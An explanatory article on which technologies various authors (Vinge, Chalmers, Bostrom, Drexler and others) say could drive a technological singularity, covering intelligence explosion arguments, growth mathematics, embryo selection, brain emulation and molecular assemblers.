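# Which technologies are said to drive a technological singularity, and why

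## What a singularity is, and what it means for a technology to drive one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast or too strange for human affairs to continue as before. Most people who write about the idea today focus on artificial intelligence (AI). Others have proposed molecular-scale engineering, genetics, robotics, computer models of the human brain, or some combination of these. A *driver* is a technology that an author believes would bring about the singularity. Which technologies count as drivers depends largely on how the author defines a singularity.

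The word "singularity" entered the subject through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the resulting changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not date the conversation, make clear which of them chose the word, or name any technology, and the memoir has nothing more on the subject. The context is general, since Ulam had just described von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science.

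In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics both men knew well, an essential singularity is a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes as close as one likes to any value. The phrase may have been a mathematician's joke about unpredictability, or only a figure of speech. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who later made the term popular, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge held that a singularity required the creation of superhuman intelligence.

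### Three meanings, three kinds of driver

In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he founded, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He called the ideas accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

Accelerating change is the claim that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given invention will arrive. The best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. A driver in this sense needs a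 long record of compounding improvement. More than one technology could have such a record, so people who hold this view tend to list several. Examples given on the online forum LessWrong are Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), Internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans.

The event horizon view treats the singularity as a limit on prediction. Humans have been the cleverest creatures on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and technology may soon produce something cleverer. Yudkowsky points out that one has to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. In the strong form of the claim, nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear. On this view, a technology drives a singularity if it produces such a mind, and it hardly matters how quickly the field was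 moving beforehand. AI would qualify, as would a good enough connection between brain and computer, but a technology that only made everyone rich would not. Vinge wrote that without superhuman minds there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that design still better machines. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as each splitting atom does in a nuclear chain reaction. Driving an explosion is a stricter test for a technology than making the future unpredictable. A drug that raised everyone's intelligence once, by a large but fixed amount, might well carry the world past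 the limit of prediction, but it would not start an explosion unless the smarter people could use their added intelligence to make a better drug, and then a better one after that.

Yudkowsky thought that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, forecasting the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI conflicts with the event horizon idea, which holds that no one can predict what happens after that point. The forecast also assumes a steady pace of change just when an intelligence explosion would make it jump.

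*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, including the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Yudkowsky dismissed that one as a definition without an argument. But Sandberg found the same three main groupings, and the choice between them settles much of the disagreement over which technologies could drive a singularity.

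### Growth that is fast and growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, so it is slightly odd to speak of "exponential" progress towards a singularity. Two short equations show the difference between exponential growth and growth that does reach a singularity. Let x be the growing quantity, such as the number of people or the speed of computers, t the time in years, k a fixed number, and dx/dt the rate at which x is growing at time t.

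In exponential growth, x grows at a rate proportional to its size, as described by the equation dx/dt = kx. If k = 0.1 and x starts at 1, x grows at a rate of 0.1 a year at first and 0.2 a year when it reaches 2. Each doubling takes just under seven years. After ten years x is about 2.7, and after a hundred years it is about 22,000. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

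If the x on the right is squared, so that dx/dt = kx², doubling x makes it grow four times as fast. The result is easiest to see by following 1/x. Its rate of change is −(1/x²) times dx/dt, which simplifies to −k, so 1/x falls at a constant rate. With the same starting values, it begins at 1 and loses 0.1 each year, reaching zero after exactly ten years. As 1/x approaches zero, x grows without limit. It reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, 8 after eight and three quarters, and 1,000 with less than four days to go. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. This is called hyperbolic growth because the curve is a hyperbola.

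Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the exponent need not be 2, since any exponent above 1 takes x to infinity at a finite date. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, for instance when the rate is x multiplied by its logarithm. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that a hyperbola may fit well for a while, perhaps across a huge range of x, but that something left out of the equation takes over before x reaches infinity.

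This happened to the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They tried assuming that a larger human population may live better and grow faster, because people communicate and can join forces against nature. Students of animal populations generally assume the opposite, that crowding slows growth. The best fit was very nearly the hyperbola above, and it reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that the doubling time on this curve shrinks from roughly 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

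Von Foerster's exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, was his birthday and a joke. The population that day was a little over 8 billion. A historian interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) said the formula had worked fairly well until about 1993. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots the reciprocal of the world's population, which follows a straight line heading for zero in 2030 but bends away from it after 2000. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the formula failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The loop depended on those choices, and they broke it.

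The episode also shows that the shape of a growth curve reveals little about what drives the growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues credited cooperation among people. Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700, when growth became roughly four times as fast as the earlier trend, and attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, larger populations contain more inventors, whose inventions feed still larger populations. All three explanations lead to much the same curve, so showing which technology is responsible requires other evidence.

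Ord adds that real feedback loops move in steps, because someone has to design and build each machine before it can help with the next. If every step takes a fixed time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and x stays finite no matter how much each step adds. For x to reach infinity, the steps must shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten them without limit. Growth could still be very fast, which is enough for most accounts of the singularity.

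### Trigger, enabler and product

Authors who name several drivers do not always say what role each one plays. A technology can be a *trigger*, which starts the runaway; an *enabler*, which makes the trigger possible but would not start a runaway alone; or a *product*, which follows from the runaway and may be the part that people notice most.

Computer chips can play different roles in a singularity, and Vinge treated them as an enabler. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks of computers and their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that all but the biological route depended largely on better hardware, and he based his forecast of a singularity between 2005 and 2030 mainly on the steady improvement of that hardware. Yet he granted that computers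 might become extremely powerful without anything waking up, in which case there would be no runaway.

Once a runaway has begun, it is also likely to produce better chips. Ord lists better chip designs and new processes for making faster chips among the things AI might contribute to its own successors.

The case for chips as a trigger is less obvious. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, separates three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip technology, and the production of more chips. If each improvement AI made to its own software led to a smaller one, progress from software alone would settle down. Progress might still run away once AI began to improve chips as well, and chip technology would then be the trigger. One could reply that AI is still the trigger, since it designs the chips.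 This dispute is partly about words, but it also concerns time. New chip factories take far longer to build than new AI models take to train, so a runaway that had to wait for factories would go through its early rounds much more slowly.

In a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, faster chips are both a cause and a result of accelerating progress. As Ord retells it, AI becomes able to do all the work of keeping Moore's law going. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The artificial researchers then run on the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed. In practice, each doubling has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and there are limits to how quickly a factory can produce a new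 kind of chip. The model still shows how lists of driving technologies can be ambiguous, since an author who includes "computers" could mean what starts the process, what sustains it or what results from it.

### The main lists

The lists come from people in different professions. Eric Drexler is an engineer who popularised nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Joy (2000) was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company, when he wrote *Why the future doesn't need us*. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a report sponsored by the US government. Joel Garreau is a journalist, Nick Bostrom a philosopher, Robin Hanson an economist, and Leonid Grinin a Russian scholar of long-run history. Some of them described a transformation of human life without calling it a singularity. Bostrom and Hanson both list whole brain emulation, a computer model of a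 particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does.

| Author | Year | Technologies named |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Machines more intelligent than any human |
| Drexler | 1986 | Molecular manufacturing (building products by placing molecules precisely with programmable machines) |
| Vinge | 1993 | AI; computer networks with their users; human–computer interfaces; biological improvement of the human intellect |
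| Joy | 2000 | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics (GNR) |
| Roco and Bainbridge | 2002 | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, cognitive science (NBIC) |
| Garreau | 2005 | Genetics, robotics, information technology, nanotechnology (GRIN) |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Genetics, nanotechnology, robotics (GNR), with strong AI counted under robotics |
| Bostrom | 2014 | AI; whole brain emulation; biological enhancement; brain–computer interfaces; networks and organisations |
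| Hanson | 2016 | Whole brain emulation |
| Grinin and co-authors | 2017 | Medical, additive, nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies (MANBRIC) |
| *Three types of intelligence explosion* | 2025 | AI software; chip technology; chip production |

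## Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom: any technology that yields superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers count a technology as a driver of the singularity if it could produce a mind greater than any human mind. The mind can be made of anything, so both a computer and a person with a carefully selected genome would qualify. All three considered several technologies and came to expect the most from machines, though for different reasons.

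### Vinge's four routes

In 1993, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks together with their users, human–computer interfaces, and biology. Of these, only AI would produce a mind with no human part.

Vinge thought every route except biology depended on computer hardware, because it was probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from a machine less powerful than a brain. Nobody knew how powerful a brain was, and estimates differed widely at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. A minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants expected machines to catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two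 years, it takes about twenty years to make up a factor of a thousand and about sixty-six to make up a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that if the gap was as large as ten billion, a singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off once engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of their own designs.

In a 2013 reprint of the essay, Vinge added that biology also depends on better hardware, though indirectly. He and Bostrom both treated the number of routes as a reason to expect that one would succeed, and a shared dependence on hardware could weaken that reasoning. If four independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 76 per cent. If they all depend on the same hardware, a failure to improve it could stop them all, and the combined chance might be little better than 30 per cent.

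In 1993, Vinge thought intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence, was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a separate machine mind, although people usually pictured an AI project. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so adding to a brain should be easier than working out what a brain does and then building a machine that does all of it. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Of the amplification projects he listed, he thought the Internet was moving fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else.

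He also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in a 2005 tournament two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Chess is a narrow game, but it shows one way amplification can fail as a route to superhuman intelligence, because the advantage of combining human and machine can disappear as the machine improves.

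### Why other advances do not count

Vinge left out other technologies because he expected ordinary progress to run into a human limit. He foresaw a "glut of technical riches" if superhuman minds never arrived, much like the future that the biologist Gunther Stent had described in 1969, a golden age that would also be the end of progress.

In a 1998 exchange with critics, Vinge reduced his thesis to the claims that superhuman intelligence would plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for some more years, and that the progress that followed would be harder for humans to understand than any before it. In the same exchange, Bostrom argued, and Vinge agreed, that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, because designing complicated machines would still be enormously difficult.

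The exclusion is partly true by definition, since Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. But it also relies on the prediction that human designers will become the bottleneck. Someone who thinks organisations of ordinary people can keep managing more complexity, as they have for centuries, has a reason to reject that prediction.

Vinge also doubted that speed alone was enough. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about this weak kind.

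### Five scenarios in 2008

By 2008 the four routes had become five. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists them from an essay that Vinge wrote for the engineering magazine:

- AI: people create superhuman intelligence in computers.
- Intelligence amplification: people become superhuman through interfaces with computers.
- Biomedical: people improve the working of their own brains.
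- Internet: humanity, together with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
- Digital Gaia: the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as one.

The last two scenarios, the Internet scenario and Digital Gaia, divide the old network route by whether humans are part of the mind. In his essay for IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Vinge thought people could argue indefinitely about whether the Internet scenario had happened, since there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because "reality itself would wake up", and that it would be nothing like a human.

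Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, called Digital Gaia a "clearcut, credible path", but he never explained in any detail how a great many small processors would become a mind. Billions of connected devices now pass on readings and carry out commands without any sign of joint intelligence. In the same talk, Vinge dropped biology from his list of paths and remarked that, in the context of amplification, "biological life doesn't have legs". He noted that the human side of a network could never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side had much more room to grow.

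By then, Vinge's emphasis had shifted towards machines. In the summary of his talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge, 2007), AIs that learn to educate themselves drive the transformation. In 2008 he thought the transformation might take only hours once a research group's experiment finally worked, based partly on how fast malicious software can spread. That comparison fits drugs and implants badly because, unlike programs, they cannot copy themselves.

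### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea into an argument whose premises a critic could deny one at a time. In his terms, "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

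1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, a forecast that now looks cautious. Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

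Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher John Searle has argued that a simulated brain might have no real mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

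### The demand for an extendible method

The second premise distinguishes most clearly between technologies. Chalmers argues that AI will lead quickly to AI+ if people produce it by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because, as he observes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible.

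Brain emulation does not clearly pass the test by itself. The first working emulation would be about as intelligent as the person whose brain it copied. Improving its accuracy would make it more like that person, but beyond a certain point would not make it more intelligent. Emulation could still help, because researchers could run many copies on fast hardware, alter them, or use them to learn how thinking works. Some other method would then have to supply the increase in intelligence.

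Chalmers expected that three ways of making AI could be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can improve a program they have written, though he doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing one from scratch. Researchers who use machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and those who use artificial evolution can improve the selection process. Today's leading AI models come from machine learning, which developers have extended many times with better algorithms, more data and more computing power.

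Brain enhancement can lead to greater-than-human intelligence without anyone building AI first. Chalmers counts a brain with implants as artificial, so one with greater-than-human intelligence would be AI+, and it might find ways to enhance itself further. But as long as a biological core remains, its processing speed and the structure of the brain may limit how intelligent it can become. He suspects that enhancement would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, after which people would either replace the core or design entirely new systems.

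Chalmers's third premise requires both an extendible method and the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker, it can then design a successor more intelligent than itself, and so on. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence exceeds a hundred times its starting level after 49 steps.

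Chalmers thought that this "proportionality thesis" was the most promising place to attack the argument. The gains might shrink with each generation, for example from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and would then compound to only about 21 per cent, however many generations there were. He replied that the thesis need not hold for every system or without limit. It is enough if one type of system keeps improving for long enough, perhaps a hundred steps.

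Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single thing. To answer them, Chalmers offers a version of his argument based on any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. A system that programs better than people could create another that programs even better, and other abilities that go along with programming would improve too. He adds that such improvement is easier to believe of the capacity to do science than of the capacity to be happy.

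### Bostrom's five paths

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" because people had used it in so many senses and it had picked up an "unholy" air of techno-utopianism. He instead considered possible routes to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest: AI, whole brain emulation, improvements to biological brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

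For AI, evolution again serves as proof that the goal is possible. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, he estimated that repeating evolution inside a computer would take too much computing power to be feasible for at least a century, unless someone found a much more efficient way. One participant in the discussion thought this might greatly overstate the difficulty. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that work, whereas gradient descent, the method behind modern neural networks, calculates which way to adjust each number in the network. The participant estimated that this difference alone could reduce the computation by a factor of ten billion. Developers have built today's AI models largely by gradient descent, without re-enacting evolution.

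Whole brain emulation needs no new theory of intelligence. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom's article in The Conversation, describes how technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and pass the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between the neurons and combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer would run the result. Bostrom thought the technology might be ready very roughly by the middle of the century, but he expected a crude and distorted mind to come before a faithful one. Even before that, programmers would probably learn enough about the brain to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain.

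When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46 per cent of those attending conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, but nobody from the group of the hundred most-cited AI authors did.

Bostrom places machines above biology mainly because a biological cortex, however much it is enhanced, can process far less information than a machine ultimately could. *SRG 4*, a later part of the reading guide, reports that he expected only modest gains from existing measures such as better nutrition, but thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. That would pass Vinge's test. But Bostrom did not think it would let humans keep up with machines, because cleverer people would advance computer science faster and so bring machine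 superintelligence sooner. Biology would therefore be an enabler, in the terms used earlier. He still welcomed biological enhancement because he wanted more competent people in charge when the machines arrived.

Bostrom judged brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence. Implanting them requires surgery that carries serious risks, and the eyes already bring information into the brain faster than a person can make sense of it, so a faster connection would not by itself improve understanding.

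Better networks and organisations can make groups of people more capable, but Bostrom saw no easy way for that alone to produce a unified mind far above the human level. He also considered whether the Internet might "wake up". In a passage quoted by organism.earth, he imagines a web-based system that has all the computing power and other resources it needs for explosive growth but lacks one crucial ingredient. That ingredient would presumably be an advance in how the system thinks, which would make the network scenario a version of the AI one.

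Bostrom and Chalmers seem to disagree about emulation, which Bostrom ranks just below AI and Chalmers doubts is extendible. Much of the difference is about speed. Chalmers stipulates that running a mind faster does not make it more intelligent, while Bostrom counts a human-like mind that works thousands of times faster as one form of superintelligence. On either view, a team of emulated scientists who did a century's work in a month would change the world. It is harder to settle whether they would count as "strong" superhumanity in Vinge's sense or would only be like his example of a dog that thinks very fast.

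### What embryo selection could achieve

Embryo selection is the easiest of the biological methods to quantify. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked how much IQ would rise if parents picked the embryo with the best genetic prospects.

IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points in the population. To estimate the gain from choosing the best of several embryos, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic prospects of embryos from the same parents have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This follows if inherited differences account for half the variation in IQ and half of that inherited variation occurs among siblings, since 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. The best of several random draws from a bell curve is expected to lie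 0.56 standard deviations above the average for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Multiplying these figures by 7.5 gives the expected gain over an embryo chosen at random.

| Choice | Best embryo above average, in standard deviations | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if the score explains a third of the variation in IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | about 3 points |
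| 1 in 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | about 9 points |
| 1 in 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | about 15 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few embryos. Going from ten to a hundred adds only about seven points, and IVF patients usually have fewer than ten usable embryos.

The last column allows for imperfect prediction. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016 and 2017, found that the common DNA variants then in use could explain at least 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores. It used this figure to calculate an upper limit of 9 IQ points for the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos. Actual genetic scores did much worse because researchers had not identified most of the relevant variants.

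An extra 10 or 15 IQ points would matter to a child, and to a country if millions of parents selected embryos, but it would not produce a mind beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years. Larger effects could build up over several generations. They also noted that growing eggs and sperm from stem cells might compress those generations. A laboratory could select an embryo, derive new eggs and sperm from it, and repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add nearly 58 points if the gain stayed at 11.5 each time, but selection tends to reduce genetic variation, and errors in the genetic scores would accumulate.

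By 2025 parents could buy the simple version from the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, which sold genetic predictions that included IQ. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that another company, Heliospect Genomics, had told undercover reporters that choosing among ten embryos would gain more than six IQ points. By the arithmetic above, a gain of six points requires a score that explains about 13 or 14 per cent of the variation in IQ and predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, which such scores often fail to do. The children are still too young for anyone to have checked the predictions against their actual IQs.

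Repeated selection is much further off. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells by a method related to cloning. Only about 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

### Brain interfaces and brain emulation now

In 1993, Vinge thought that a link between brain and computer carrying even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes placed with great precision. Adding a fast channel alongside those the brain already has would be harder still, and he wondered about placing the electrodes in animal embryos so that the brain could grow around them.

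Since then, work on brain implants has mostly aimed to restore lost abilities. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, operated on its first patient in January 2024 and had about twenty users by early 2026, all with paralysis, who move a cursor or control other devices by thought. In a 2023 Stanford study, a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. This was a remarkable recovery for her, but the connection is very slow by Vinge's standards, since an English word carries only around ten bits of information.

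Faster brain-computer interfaces may not help healthy people much. The Caltech neurobiologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second when typing, talking or playing video games, although their senses take in roughly a billion. If that is right, the limit lies inside the brain, as Bostrom suspected, and a faster connection would not remove it. An interface could still amplify intelligence by passing some of the thinking to a computer, but then most of the improvement would come from the AI.

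Emulation has made more progress than interfaces towards the goal Bostrom set for it, but also has much further to go. In October 2024 an international consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Researchers used it to build a simple computer model that predicts which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which has about 500 million connections but less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

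Computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle to emulating a human brain. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the journalist John Horgan estimated that a brain with a quadrillion connections, each handling ten signals a second, performs 10 quadrillion operations a second. He wrote that supercomputers would exceed this within a decade. One reached that speed in 2011, and the fastest are now more than a hundred times as powerful. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, because scanning and interpretation lag far behind. A wiring diagram does not show how strong every connection is, how it changes with learning, or how hormones and other chemicals affect it. The neurobiologist Steven Rose objected in the same issue that such processes might raise the brain's true computing power by many orders of magnitude. Biologists have known since the 1980s how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C.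 elegans* connect, but they still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour in a computer.

### Can any of them overtake AI?

*Biological superintelligence*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that brain-based routes still deserve a serious attempt. It proposes using AI that is well below human level in most respects to speed up biology and engineering, to try to enhance human minds before artificial general intelligence arrives. This plan depends partly on AI improving slowly and smoothly. It also requires AI to help biologists more than it helps AI researchers, which is unlikely because biology has longer delays. A team can train and test a new AI model within months, while an implant needs years of clinical trials, and a child from an embryo selected in 2026 will not be doing research until about 2050.

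None of the three technologies is now a serious rival to AI for producing the first superhuman mind. Emulation could become one if a treaty or the limits of present methods stopped AI progress for several decades. Repeated embryo selection could too, though it would raise ethical objections long before it worked.

The economist Robin Hanson has a more general objection to the amplification of human intelligence. People make the easiest improvements first, so each one is harder than the last, and being slightly cleverer may not make up for the extra difficulty. There is some support for this in the history of IQ. Average scores rose for much of the twentieth century, probably thanks in part to better food and more schooling. But a child can benefit only once from no longer being malnourished, and in Norway scores have fallen among men born since the mid-1970s.

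One reply is that humans are probably far below the upper limit of intelligence. In another passage that organism.earth reproduces, Bostrom suggests that we are better thought of as the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that we filled that niche because we got there first. Genetic evidence gives this reply some support. Thousands of DNA variants each affect intelligence slightly, so selection could continue for many generations before exhausting them. Plant breeders in Illinois, for example, have been selecting maize for its oil since 1896 and have raised the oil content from about 5 per cent to more than 20.

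This answers the claim that there is little left to gain, but not Hanson's point about cost. An intelligence explosion requires each gain to make the next one easier to find, and a cleverer geneticist still has to wait for the embryos to develop. Machines avoid that delay, though they may have diminishing returns of their own. In 1998 Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never happened. They might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule he invented, which says that the usefulness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same small amount, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in what computers could do. Vinge suggested watching how engineers built their largest systems. He would bet that the rule held if they went on specifying every step, but he thought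 a singularity more likely if they began to get results from less predictable methods that resembled biology. Neural networks, which developers train on examples and cannot fully explain, are one such method.

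## Drexler: molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler used the name "assembler" for a programmable machine that places molecules precisely. An assembler need not be intelligent, so molecular manufacturing does not meet the test that Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom applied. But it has its own feedback loop, because an assembler could build another assembler. Drexler expected assemblers to change the world within ten to fifty years, so by 2036 at the latest.

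### From proteins to assemblers

Drexler calls almost all existing manufacturing "bulk technology", because flint chippers, foundries and chip factories all handle huge numbers of atoms at once. Chemists mostly do the same, mixing molecules in a liquid and letting them collide, which gives little control over where on a large molecule a reaction takes place. Living cells have more control. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Drexler takes ribosomes as proof that molecular machines can follow a program and build other molecular machines.

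Drexler planned to reach the assembler in two stages, beginning with proteins. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) had already proposed designing new proteins as machine parts. At the time nobody could predict how a natural chain of amino acids would fold, and some biochemists concluded that protein design was far off. Drexler replied that a designer has an easier task than a scientist studying nature, because the designer can choose chains whose folding is easy to predict. In a 1988 postscript he noted that design had progressed substantially compared with prediction.

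Protein machines stop working when they dry out, freeze or get too hot, so in the second stage engineers would use them to build machines from tougher materials such as diamond. An arm about a hundred atoms long would press a reactive molecule against the workpiece until a bond formed, then move to the next position in its program. Drexler thought such machines could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. But he also wrote in the same book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", a line quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle.

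### How fast assemblers could multiply

A fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second, so Drexler assumed that an assembler could place a million atoms a second. He estimated that the assembler would contain a million atoms and its simple mechanical computer about a hundred million. The whole system came to less than 150 million, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

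A single machine making one copy after another would produce 36 in ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and there are 36 doublings in ten hours:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

Drexler gives this number as "over 68 billion". A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so 69 billion of them would weigh little more than a milligram. If they kept copying themselves, their total mass would pass a tonne after about 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after about 38, which agrees with Drexler's "less than a day" and "less than two days".

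The calculation leaves out most of what would slow the machines down. Drexler partly acknowledges this when he adds that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then. The simplest assembler in his more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), would need carefully prepared molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it as floating in a solution of several kinds of molecule, each with a reactive end and a handle, which chemists have made by ordinary methods. The assembler could multiply no faster than a chemical plant supplied these molecules. A tonne of assemblers would need another tonne of feedstock to double within the next 17 minutes.

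The machines would also need energy and a way to get rid of heat. They produce heat throughout their volume but lose it only through their surface, so cooling becomes harder as the mass grows. Drexler wrote that a sheet of assembler arms working at a million atoms a second would take over a year to build a slab one metre thick. Arms fast enough to finish it in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks, and might wreck themselves. He proposed making small blocks elsewhere and stacking them.

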